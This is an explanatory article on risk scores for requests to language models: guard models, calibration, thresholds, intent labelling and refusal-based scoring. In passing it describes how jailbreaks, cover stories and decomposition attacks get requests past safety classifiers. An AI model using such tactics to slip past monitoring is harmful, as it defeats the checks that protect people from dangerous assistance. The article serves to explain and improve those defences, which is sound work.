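# Risk scores for requests to language models: where they come from, what they measure and how thresholds use them

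## How a request becomes a score and a score becomes a decision

A risk score is a number that a computer system assigns to a request to a language model, and it should be higher when answering the request is more dangerous. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use language models, as do programs that write code or search the web for a user. A few of their many users want help with a cyberattack or a weapon, and the companies that run these services don't have enough staff to read every message before the model answers. They therefore compute a score for each request and act when it reaches a fixed value, called the threshold.

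People often interpret the score as the probability that the sender means harm, which would make it an intent score. That interpretation is right only if the score's developers trained it to measure intent, and they often train it to measure something else.

### From request to action

Suppose a user asks how a piece of malware spread from one office computer to the rest of a company's network. Both an analyst cleaning up after the attack and someone planning another would have reason to ask this. The request is dual-use, meaning that the answer serves both legitimate and harmful purposes.

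The system first assembles the request, which consists of the user's message and the conversation it belongs to, and can include material the user never typed. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists memory, files, web search results and content from connected services among the things the company's automated checks read, and warns that any of these can trigger a block. A classifier, or the language model itself, then gives the request a single score, such as 0.82. If the operator has set the threshold at 0.7, the system flags the request.

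The system may refuse a flagged request, send it to a human reviewer, or pass it to a less capable model, which is known as fallback. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a flagged biology question goes to Opus 5, which could give a malicious user less help. The flag may also only trigger a second, more careful score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends about 10% of it to one that uses more. A mistaken flag at the first stage therefore adds some computing time but does not cause a refusal.

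People choose the threshold, and they can set it cautiously. Anthropic deliberately has its cybersecurity classifiers flag some requests that are probably benign, to miss fewer dangerous ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a "safety margin".

### Where the number comes from

After its first round of training, a language model will continue almost any text, including instructions for a poison. Developers therefore use further training, called safety tuning, to make it decline, or limit its help with, harmful requests. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists several methods. Preference optimisation steers the model towards answers that raters prefer, adversarial training exposes it to attacks during training, and unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge. None of these methods has stopped users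 from finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its training should have prevented.

A refusal is text, such as "I can't help with that", that the model generates instead of an answer. Models usually pick each piece of text at random, according to computed probabilities, so the same request can produce a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. If a model declined 93 of 100 identical attempts, its refusal probability for that request would be roughly 0.93. This probability can be used as a risk score, but it reflects everything the developers trained the model to decline, which includes more than dangerous requests.

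A guard model only classifies requests or answers as safe or unsafe. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses labelled by Meta's in-house red team (staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses). The guard receives a written list of prohibited categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" and the categories violated. Liu and colleagues point out that because a guard is separate from the main model, it can still block content after a jailbreak has defeated the main model's training. Large operators now use both kinds of protection. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, describes trained refusals, separate classifiers and later offline detection as layers of one approach.

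### From logits to a probability

A guard model replies with a word, and a threshold needs a number. The number was there before the word. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary: a raw score, positive or negative, for that token as the next one. A function called softmax converts logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all, so that the outcomes are positive and add up to 1. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the general formula. For two tokens, "unsafe" with logit u and "safe" with logit s, it comes down to this:

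p(unsafe) = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

If the logit for "unsafe" (u) is 2.0 and the logit for "safe" (s) is 0.5, then e^u is 7.39, e^s is 1.65, and the probability of "unsafe" is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 0.82. The probability depends only on the gap between the logits, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. The gap, here 1.5, equals the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). A gap of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 and a gap of 6 gives 0.998, so when the probability is already near 1, a large increase in the gap changes it very little. Someone who wants to place a threshold among very high scores may find the gap easier to work with.

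The score depends on whether the probabilities of the two labels are rescaled. The softmax covers the model's whole vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, and might give "unsafe" 0.45, "safe" 0.10 and all other tokens together 0.45. Liu and colleagues discard the other tokens and rescale the two labels to add up to 1, which gives "unsafe" a score of 0.82 again. An engineer who used the raw probability of "unsafe" would record 0.45 for the same request and model. With a threshold of 0.5, the rescaled score would exceed the threshold and the raw one would not. The total probability of the other tokens should be small for a guard model that has learned to open with one of the two labels, but it may not be for a general-purpose model.

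### One day of traffic

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. Here, "malicious" and "harmful" mean the same thing, although in practice a request can be one without the other. The prevalence, the share of all requests that are harmful, is 0.1%. The operator picks a threshold at which the system flags 900 of the malicious requests and 1% of the harmless ones.

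| | Malicious | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Passed | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| All | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the system flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 9,990 of 999,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, here only 900 of 10,890, or 8.3%, so about eleven of every twelve flagged requests are harmless.

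The three rates hang together in one formula:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

When prevalence is this low, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 9.1%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1%, with recall still at 90%, would raise it to 47%. Accuracy is useless here because a system that flags nothing classifies 99.9% of requests correctly.

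If anything, the example assumes too many malicious requests. When Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, sampled prompts from OpenAI's users, 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful content with threats, or 400 and 170 in a million. Test sets contain a much larger share of harmful items. *Safety-Flag*, a July 2026 benchmark by Hu, draws on seven safety datasets and keeps harmful and benign items at about half each, which is sensible for comparing models. At that prevalence, the system in the table would have a precision of 98.9%, so precision on a balanced test is almost no guide to precision in everyday use.

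Hu's results also show how much real models differ. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model instructed to act as a moderator, flagged 85% of benign items and missed 8% of harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of benign items and missed 54% of harmful ones. At those rates, in the running example, Llama-3.1-8B would raise about 847,000 false alarms a day, while OLMo-2-7B would raise about 98,000 and miss 541 malicious requests. Both would probably do better on ordinary traffic, since some of the benign items were included because they resemble harmful ones.

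Operators don't know the true labels on live traffic, so they tend to report the share of all traffic that they flag. When few requests are malicious, this share is close to the false-positive rate (1.09% against 1% in the table). Very small shares can mislead. Cunningham and colleagues report flagging 0.05% of production traffic, which would be 500 flags a day in the running example. Even if all of them were correct, recall could not exceed 50%. The rate is presumably workable because the target of their system, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, is much rarer than one request in a thousand.

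### Ranking quality and calibration

A score can be good in two separate ways. Ranking quality is how reliably harmful requests score higher than harmless ones, whatever the absolute values. Calibration is how closely scores match the actual frequency of harmful requests. If the scores are well calibrated, 80% of requests that score 0.8 should be harmful.

Take ten requests that a first filter has already picked out, five of them malicious, and let two classifiers score them.

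| | Malicious among them | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five less suspicious requests | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Five more suspicious requests | 4 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

A and B rank the requests in the same order, so both have an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.80. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. But only A is calibrated. B gives a score of 0.90 to a group in which one request in five is malicious. The sum of the scores, which is the expected number of malicious requests, is 5 for A, which is correct, and 9.45 for B. A threshold of 0.5 flags five requests under A and all ten under B. With a threshold of 0.95, B makes the same decisions as A does at 0.5.

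Calibration therefore matters only for some uses. A review team that can read 500 requests a day needs only a ranking to pick the 500 most suspicious. Ranking is also enough when the operator finds the threshold by trial. Cunningham and colleagues set one of their thresholds so that the classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and it doesn't matter whether the score at that point is 0.6 or 0.97. A rule such as "block whenever the probability of malice exceeds 10%" does need calibration, because it treats the score as a probability. An operator also needs calibration to estimate the number of malicious requests in a day by adding up their scores, to apply one threshold to two different models, or to tell a reviewer that a case is 80% likely to be malicious.

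A medical example shows that a score can rank people well and still misstate their risk. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two formulas for a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which other researchers had tested on two million people in the United Kingdom. The formulas ranked patients almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but the second overestimated their risk. Doctors customarily treat a risk of 20% as high, and at that threshold the first formula would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 and the second would select 206.

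Van Calster and colleagues add that a formula developed where a disease is common tends to overestimate risk where it is rare. Guard models have an extreme version of this problem. Based on the category counts from Inan and colleagues, 48% of the labelled prompts for Llama Guard were unsafe, against 0.1% in the running example, so the scores of such a model would probably be far too high on ordinary traffic until corrected. Such a correction can leave every label and the order of the scores unchanged. Hu did this for six general-purpose models by fitting a single number for each, which cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

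### A short history

The practice began with comment sections. In 2017 a team at Google released Perspective API, a free service that scored comments for toxicity, and by 2021 it was handling about 500 million requests a day, according to the news site OODA Loop. Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) cites Lucy Vasserman, Perspective API's engineering manager, for the claim that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also used it to evaluate their language models' output and to cut harmful text from training data. The last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) call it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research and worry about the consequences of its closure.

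OpenAI built its own moderation classifier, which Markov and colleagues described in 2022. It covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and OpenAI trained it partly on the company's real traffic because models trained on public datasets did badly there. In December 2023 Inan and colleagues argued that such tools were poorly suited to moderating chatbots because they enforced one fixed policy and did not distinguish a user who asks for something from an assistant that supplies it. Their model, Llama Guard, took its policy as written input, and anyone could download it. Anthropic then turned to classifiers against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported extra refusals on 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, a rate that its successor reduced a year later. By 2026 Anthropic was running automated checks on every user request to Fable 5. Perspective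 scored how toxic a comment reads, whereas several of these checks detect requests related to a field of work, such as virology or writing software exploits, in which even a polite request can be dangerous.

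## Deciding what the score should measure

"Risk score" can mean at least five different quantities, and the same request may score close to 0 on one and close to 1 on another. Nobody can say whether a score is right until the operator has decided which quantity to measure.

### Five targets for one request

Suppose a user names a file-transfer program, describes a memory error in it, and asks for code proving that an outsider could use the error to take over the machine. Security testers write such code to persuade companies to repair their servers, and criminals write it to break in. The values in this table are invented.

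| Target | What the score estimates | Value for this request | What could change it while the words stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Probability that the sender means harm | 0.03, if 3 in 100 people who send it are criminals | A different sender |
| Topic | Probability that the request concerns a listed subject, here attack code | 0.99 | Only a new definition of the subject |
| Policy breach | Probability that the request breaks the operator's written rules | 0.50, if the rules demand permission from the machine's owner and the user mentions none | New rules |
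| Harm | Damage that a full answer could do | Low if everyone has installed a repaired version, high if 100,000 servers still run the old one | A software update |
| Refusal | Probability that a particular model declines | 0.40, if it declines 40 of 100 attempts | A new version of the model |

With a threshold of 0.7, a topic score would flag this request, while an intent, policy or refusal score would let it pass. Harm is an amount of damage, not a probability, so someone has to define a scale for it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, used a model to grade harm from negligible to high by combining the severity of the worst outcome with its likelihood.

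In one case from the same paper, rewording a request changed whether the model refused it without changing the potential harm. The researchers asked o3, an OpenAI model, for the electrical details needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a request for the same information began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen".

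A refusal score also needs a definition of refusal. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) distinguishes four outcomes of a cybersecurity request. The model can refuse, comply, or give bounded help, which is useful but leaves out the operational part. The provider's system can also block the request before the model writes anything. If 100 attempts produced 40 refusals, 10 blocks, 30 bounded answers and 20 full ones, the refusal probability could be 0.40 if the developer counts only refusals, 0.50 if blocks are included, or 0.80 if bounded answers are included too.

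A dangerous request does not always lead to a harmful exchange. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examines 41,944 pairs of prompts and answers, from 6,000 prompts and seven models. Only 1,535 pairs (3.7%) were harmful. The labels for prompts agreed weakly with the labels for pairs, mainly because the models answered many malicious prompts safely. At least one model failed on 509 of the prompts, but all seven failed on only 18. A guard model that predicted every prompt label correctly would therefore be poor at predicting which conversations go wrong, and the right prediction would depend on which model answers.

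According to Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's rules on illicit behaviour used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. They now depend on "meaningful facilitation", meaning whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A model asked how car thieves work now gives a broad overview of well-known methods. Intent still matters in one case. If a user says outright that they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even information that the rules would otherwise allow.

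### Why text alone cannot settle intent

Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot, in the same words, how much of a common heart drug would kill an adult. Nurses, students, novelists and worried parents send 9,900 of these requests, and people who plan to poison someone send the other 100. So 1% of the senders are malicious. This is ten times the prevalence assumed earlier for all traffic, because the question is unusually suspicious.

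A system that reads only the text must give all 10,000 requests the same score, s. One way to judge the score is by its average squared error, counting a malicious sender as 1 and a harmless one as 0:

average error = 0.01 × (1 − s)² + 0.99 × s²

The derivative is zero at s = 0.01, where the error is 0.0099, compared with 0.80 for a score of 0.9. For any share p of malicious senders, the same calculation gives s = p, so the best possible score is the share of malicious senders among everyone who sends those words. A larger model or more training data can't improve on it. The score would be perfectly calibrated for this group but couldn't rank the people in it, so any threshold would flag either all 10,000 of them or none.

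In practice, people phrase things differently. A poisoner may ask for a drug that a doctor wouldn't notice, and a nurse may mention a patient's chart. A good classifier will use such details as evidence. The limit applies to senders whose text is the same. It also makes the right score depend on the service, because fewer of the people who ask the same question will be poisoners, as a share, on a hospital's internal chatbot than on a public website.

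Evidence from outside the text can separate people who send the same words. Bayes' rule states how much each piece should count:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds are the number of malicious senders divided by the number of harmless ones, here 100/9,900, or 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is the rate of the evidence among malicious senders divided by its rate among harmless ones. The table uses invented rates for two facts about an account.

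| Evidence about the account | Malicious senders who have it | Harmless senders who have it | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the sender is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 1 | 1% |
| It once asked how to hide a poisoning from a coroner | 30 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 30 | 23% |
| It belongs to a verified hospital employee | 5 of 100 | 4,950 of 9,900 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Both | n/a | n/a | 3 | 2.9% |

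The question about the coroner multiplies the odds that the sender is malicious by 30, but more than three quarters of the people who asked it are harmless. Some may be writing crime novels. The last row multiplies the two ratios, which is correct only if the facts are independent among malicious senders and among harmless ones. Two suspicious questions from one conversation usually aren't independent, so multiplying their ratios would count much of the evidence twice.

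Multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds. The calculation for the coroner question becomes −4.60 + 3.40 = −1.19 (with rounding), which corresponds to 23%. If a guard model's scores are calibrated as probabilities of intent, and its input did not already include the evidence about the account, an engineer can therefore add that evidence directly to the gap between the model's "unsafe" and "safe" logits.

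The rates are hard to find because an operator seldom learns what a sender meant to do. Investigations of suspended accounts provide some evidence, but only about people careless enough to attract attention. Most "intent" labels therefore record what a reader inferred from a message, so a score that matches them is calibrated to readers' opinions of senders.

### How people and models label intent

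Yuan and colleagues had a language model sort requests into three classes, using the conversation up to the user's last message. A score of 0 meant "definitely benign" and 2 meant "definitely malicious". A score of 1 meant dual-use, which here also implied that the intent was unclear. They used the classes to break down their test results. They call intent "relatively subjective", giving the example of a request to exploit a buffer overflow (a common memory error). They also write that their classifier leans conservative, labelling some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

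Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, adapted this scheme to a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1 and had six language models judge queries on it. One set of 300 queries asked for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields, such as an assessment of someone's creditworthiness. Gemma rated 13% of them benign and 59% dual-use, while Llama rated more than 80% benign and 16% dual-use. On 56 queries about violence and other overt harms, the dual-use share ranged from 6% for Gemma to 35% for Llama. Llama Guard rated 64% of the queries in the first set safe in English and 30% safe in Hindi translation, although translation does not change the intent behind a query.

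The same judges also rated answers, and the paper reports their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. For answers to the English queries on overt harms, alpha was 0.90 on whether the answer was a refusal and 0.60 on whether it was safe. For answers to the queries on decisions and advice, alpha on safety was −0.04. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict on these answers 74% of the time, but most verdicts were "safe", so judges would often agree by chance. These figures suggest that refusal is the easiest of the five targets to label, because anyone can see it in the text, and that harm is much harder to label in subtle cases.

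A 0.5 on this scale doesn't mean a 50% probability that the sender is malicious. A careful labeller would give the question about the heart drug 0.5 because the intent is unclear, though only 1% of its senders in the example are malicious. Averaging such labels to estimate the number of malicious users would give a figure 50 times too high. The middle class also combines two judgments, that the sender's intent is unclear and that the answer could be misused. The second is about harm and can be true even when the sender is obviously innocent.

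People disagree as well. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 between annotators who labelled the same prompts safe or harmful in a dataset built from difficult prompts. Kappa, like alpha, corrects for chance agreement. In the audit for *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, one person marked 161 of 1,050 exchanges as harmful and another marked 103. Replacing people with models doesn't remove the disagreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of samples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, even when both models came from the same family.

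Such disagreement limits how good any classifier can appear. If two labellers differ on 15% of requests, a classifier can match at most one of them on each of those requests, so its average agreement with the pair can't exceed 92.5%.

### Whether modelling intent helps

Even an uncertain guess about intent might help a guard model label a request correctly. Ferrao and colleagues tested this by training guard models to state the user's intent before labelling the request. They took prompts from WildGuardMix, a public collection of safe and harmful prompts, and kept those that a set of classifiers gave a harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65. Annotators described the user's intent in one sentence and rated the harm on a four-point scale, producing 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts. For training, the researchers reduced the ratings to safe or harmful.

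Their most informative comparison uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each prompt several times and training strengthens the attempts that earn more reward. Two copies of Llama-3.1-8B learned to write some reasoning, an intent and a label. The first copy earned its reward for the correct format and label. The second also had to write an intent of suitable length that a judge model considered faithful to the annotator's. Over five public test sets, the average F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are) was 0.818 for the first copy and 0.836 for the second. GPT-5.4 without special training scored 0.815, and the best existing guard scored 0.809.

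The gain is modest, and the 95% confidence intervals (0.807–0.830 and 0.824–0.847) overlap slightly. The second copy did better on XSTest (0.958 against 0.904), which contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and on ToxicChat (0.743 against 0.685), which comes from real conversations. It did slightly worse on two of the other three. Because both copies wrote down an intent, the difference between them measures the value of rewarding an accurate one. A simpler experiment in the same paper supports the broader claim. In that experiment, a model trained to write the intent and the label clearly outperformed one trained to write the label alone.

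However, the annotators inferred intent from the prompt alone, and the test sets contain harm labels. The study therefore supports using intent as an intermediate step towards a harm label, but it doesn't show that the guard can tell what a sender really wants.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *IntentionReasoner*, report a much larger gain. Their guard reasons about intent, places a query in one of four classes from "completely unharmful" to "completely harmful", and rewrites borderline queries to remove the harmful part. They trained it on about 163,000 queries, and its largest version reached an F1 of 99.4 out of 100, against 77.9 for the best of the guards they compared it with. But any wrong label on a harmless query counted as an error for an ordinary guard, while IntentionReasoner was marked wrong only if it labelled the query "completely harmful". WildGuard, a separate guard,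 judged whether the rewritten queries were safe, and its verdicts had also been part of the reward used to train IntentionReasoner. Rewriting may well be useful, but the gap between 77.9 and 99.4 is weak evidence of how well the guard recognises intent.

The prompts in all these test sets are unrelated to one another, so a model could do well by learning which topics and phrases tend to go with harm. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by holding the task fixed and varying only the intent that the prompt expresses. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them. The benchmark has 805 prompts in 115 sets. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. Four students reviewed the sets and judged that nearly all of the prompts expressed the intent they were meant to. Twenty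 models then answered the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers.

The researchers compare two measures. Mean safety is the share of all answers that are safe, and triplet safety is the share of sets in which the benign, dual-use and malicious versions all get safe answers. If three of the nine answers in three sets are unsafe, mean safety is 67%. Triplet safety is also 67% if all three unsafe answers are in one set, but it is zero if each set has one. In the actual results, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B had similar mean safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher triplet safety.

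Small changes in wording also affected whether the models answered safely. When the researchers gave the models five wordings of each dual-use request, all five answers were safe in 53% of cases, all five were unsafe in 21%, and the answers were mixed in 25%. A risk score based on a model's answer to a single wording would therefore also vary with the wording.

Uppaal and colleagues took the dual-use prompts that had received unsafe answers, showed each one again to the model that had answered it, and asked which kind of response was appropriate. Sometimes the model chose a full answer, which suggests that it had not recognised the risk. In other cases, especially with GPT-5.4, it chose a limited answer or a refusal, even though it had earlier given unsafe details. A model's stated judgment of a request can therefore differ from how it answers that request.

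OpenSafeIntent shows that current models respond inconsistently to stated intent, so modelling intent explicitly might help. It doesn't test this, because it doesn't compare models that reason explicitly about intent with models that don't. Its prompts are synthetic, and its automatic grader was least reliable on dual-use prompts, where reliability mattered most. On those prompts, the grader's harm ratings differed from people's by 0.78 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3, while people's ratings differed from one another's by 0.56.

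### When senders lie about their intent

The malicious prompts in OpenSafeIntent reveal their purpose, but a real attacker has good reason to hide it. Claims that are easy to fake lose their value as evidence of harmlessness once attackers learn that the system rewards them. Suppose 40% of the harmless people who ask about the heart drug say that they are nurses, and only 5% of the poisoners do. The claim then has a likelihood ratio of 0.125 and lowers the probability of malice from 1% to 0.13%. If poisoners learn that the claim works and 80% of them start making it, the ratio rises to 2 and the claim raises the probability from 1% to 2%.

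An admission of harmful intent is different, because a poisoner gains nothing by making one. OpenAI's rule is to refuse users who announce a plan to hurt someone. Some of these announcements are jokes or fiction, but attackers can't exploit the rule by lying, although they can avoid triggering it.

Some lies also contradict the rest of the message, as when a request claims to be for a novel and then asks for exact quantities. Reading the message more carefully can expose these lies, but not lies that leave no evidence in the text. Ferrao and colleagues found that their basic intent-aware guard often accepted cover stories like the novel. On WildGuardTest, which has many adversarial prompts, 69% of its errors were harmful prompts that it had labelled safe. At least one of their three more advanced training methods corrected 69% of all its errors on that set. About 30% of the errors across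 their three test sets remained after every method, and many of these were cover stories or dual-use requests.

A more direct response is to ask users for evidence that is hard to fake. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests first detecting every request for a dual-use capability, so that the score measures topic, and then using a separate method to judge whether the request is legitimate. One such method is to require authorisation, for example as a certified cybersecurity expert. The paper calls this hypothetical, but AI companies have since opened verification programmes. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) develops a similar scheme, in which the system refuses ambiguous requests by default and users can unlock a category of knowledge by completing its verification. For example, the system would answer a question about the surface proteins of a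 virus only if the user had the required biosafety certification.

The paper argues that this would also hinder decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a dangerous task into innocent-looking questions, since each question would still need credentials. That holds only if the topic detector recognises the parts, and it is likely to miss those that look innocent. Verification also can't rule out a malicious insider or a stolen account. In the example above, 5 of the 100 poisoners were verified hospital employees. A student or hobbyist with a good reason to ask may also have no credentials.

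Yuan and colleagues judge the answer instead. Their safe-completion training first teaches a model to choose between a direct answer, a limited, general answer, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each answer with the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A detailed but clearly unsafe answer might score 0.9 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a useful general answer 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Lying about the sender's purpose should then help less, because dangerous details lose the reward no matter who asks for them.

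The researchers tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, which differed only in their safety training, and running both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The version with safe-completion training gave safer answers to dual-use prompts than the version with refusal training, and the two were about equally safe on benign and malicious prompts. In a separate review of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, people rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 Thinking also had safe-completion training, and 14.7% of its unsafe answers about biology were rated as moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. That comparison is weaker evidence for the method because the two models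 differ in many other ways.

A general answer to a dual-use request can still be unsafe. In OpenSafeIntent, the grader judged 58% of general answers to such requests unsafe, slightly more than the 52% for direct answers. Only 19% were unsafe when the model first turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with that. An operator who adopts this approach still has to decide, before the model answers, which requests need extra checks. A score used for that decision has to predict what the answer could contain.

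### Writing the target down and testing it

An operator can settle most of these questions before training or buying a classifier. The following procedure needs a few people and about a thousand requests.

1. **Start from the action.** A score that leads to a ban should measure intent, since a ban punishes the sender. A score that decides whether to withhold an answer should measure harm. Topic is enough for choosing which requests get a more expensive check, and refusal probability is useful for comparing versions of a model.

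2. **Write the target as one sentence that names the event, the evidence and the judge.** For instance: "The score is the probability that a full answer to the last message would contain working attack code for software still in use, as two security engineers would judge from the whole conversation." A sentence like "the score measures how risky the request is" leaves each labeller to choose a different target.

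3. **Define the classes and split up the middle one.** The codebook in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) calls a request benign only if it has "no reasonable malicious interpretation", and ambiguous if it could be either benign or malicious. A strict reader could put almost any practical question in the ambiguous class. It is better to ask separately whether the labeller can tell what the sender wants and whether the answer could do harm.

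4. **Change one thing at a time.** *Let Them Down Easy!* pairs the same question, such as how to make fire without matches, with a benign and a malicious motive. Labellers should change their answer between the two if the target is intent, and keep it if the target is topic or harm. Paraphrases and translations should leave the label unchanged for every target except refusal.

5. **Have at least two people label the same requests independently.** They shouldn't see the classifier's score or each other's labels. The sample should include ordinary traffic as well as borderline cases, because agreement on one says little about agreement on the other.

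6. **Measure agreement beyond chance.** Suppose two people label 1,000 requests, each flags 50, and they both flag the same 20. They agree on 940 requests, or 94%. Two people who flagged 5% at random would agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5%. Kappa is the achieved share of the possible improvement over chance, (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37. Of the 80 requests that at least one person flagged, they agreed on only a quarter.

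7. **Check a model's labels against people's before using it as a labeller.** Several models that agree with one another may share a bias, so the comparison should cover each language and subject that the service handles.

8. **Read the disagreements, revise the definitions and label a fresh sample.** Reusing the old requests would mostly test whether people remember the discussion. If the labellers still disagree because the text doesn't contain the answer, they need more evidence, such as the account's history, or the operator needs a different target. If they disagree about values, the operator can make a rule or keep the share of labellers who chose "harmful" as the label, in which case a score of 0.8 means that 80% of labellers would be expected to object.

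## Getting a score from the safety-tuned model itself

A safety-tuned model has learned which requests to decline, so an operator can get a risk score from it without a separate guard model. The four ways to do this differ in cost and in how much of the model the operator needs to see.

| Method | What the operator reads | Extra work per request | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting refusals | Many sampled answers | Up to 100 answers | Text only |
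| First-token probabilities | The model's probabilities for the first token of its answer | Almost none | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary |
| Asking for a verdict | A word, a number, or the probabilities of the possible verdicts | One very short answer | Text, or the probabilities of a few tokens |
| Probe | The model's internal activations | Almost none | The model's internals |

### Counting refusals

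*Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) estimates a prompt's refusal probability by sampling 100 answers from Llama 2 and taking the share that begin with one of several stock refusal phrases. This method needs only the text of the answers, so it also works with a model behind a commercial service. The operator must leave some randomness in the sampling, because if the model always picks the most likely token, all 100 answers are the same and the score can only be 0 or 1.

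Hu and colleagues tried the method on 200 prompts from ToxicChat, half of them toxic. At the best threshold, it classified 80.5% of them correctly. But when they allowed a false-positive rate of at most 1%, recall fell to zero. Some harmless prompts had apparently produced 100 refusals out of 100, so any threshold that let those through would flag nothing. Hu and colleagues suspect sampling error. A request with a true refusal probability of 0.98 has a 13% chance of producing 100 refusals in a row, which makes it look the same as a request that the model always declines. A request with a probability of 0.02 has the same chance of producing none.

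Generating the answers also takes a prohibitive amount of computation. At 300 tokens per answer, a score based on 100 answers takes 30,000 tokens. An operator could stop each answer after ten tokens, because most refusals are recognisable by then, but each score would still take 1,000 tokens. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that 87 of 91 refusals by the model Qwen2.5-7B began "I'm sorry, but I".

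The score also depends on the list of stock phrases. One list, in *TuCo* (2025), contains "However,", "illegal" and "Hello!", which also occur in ordinary answers, so a score from such a list would partly measure the model's style.

### Reading the first token

One pass through the request, which the model has to make anyway, gives the probability of every possible first token and can replace the 100 answers. Hu and colleagues add up the probabilities of tokens that usually open a refusal:

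first-token refusal probability = p("Sorry") + p("Cannot") + p("I") + …

The new score approximates the refusal probability reasonably well and has no sampling error. With "Sorry" as the only refusal word and the 200 prompts split at the median of each score, the two methods agreed on 86% of the prompts. In the same small test, the logit of "I" alone identified 24 of the 100 toxic prompts without flagging any harmless ones.

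Suppose the refusal words together get a probability of 0.0004 on a request for a bread recipe, and 0.02 on a request for an email that tricks people into revealing their passwords. These scores rank the requests correctly, and the second is 50 times the first. But each score is the probability that this particular model opens its answer with one of these words, not the probability of harm. Even at 0.02, the model would most likely write the email, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag neither request.

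The operator therefore has to fit the threshold to data. One way is to score 10,000 harmless requests from the service's own traffic and set the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score, which gives a false-positive rate of 1%. If that threshold is 0.003, the system flags the email and passes the recipe. To turn the score into a probability, the operator also needs harmful examples. If people labelled 1,000 requests from ordinary traffic that scored near 0.02 and found 30 harmful ones, the probability of harm at that score would be 3%.

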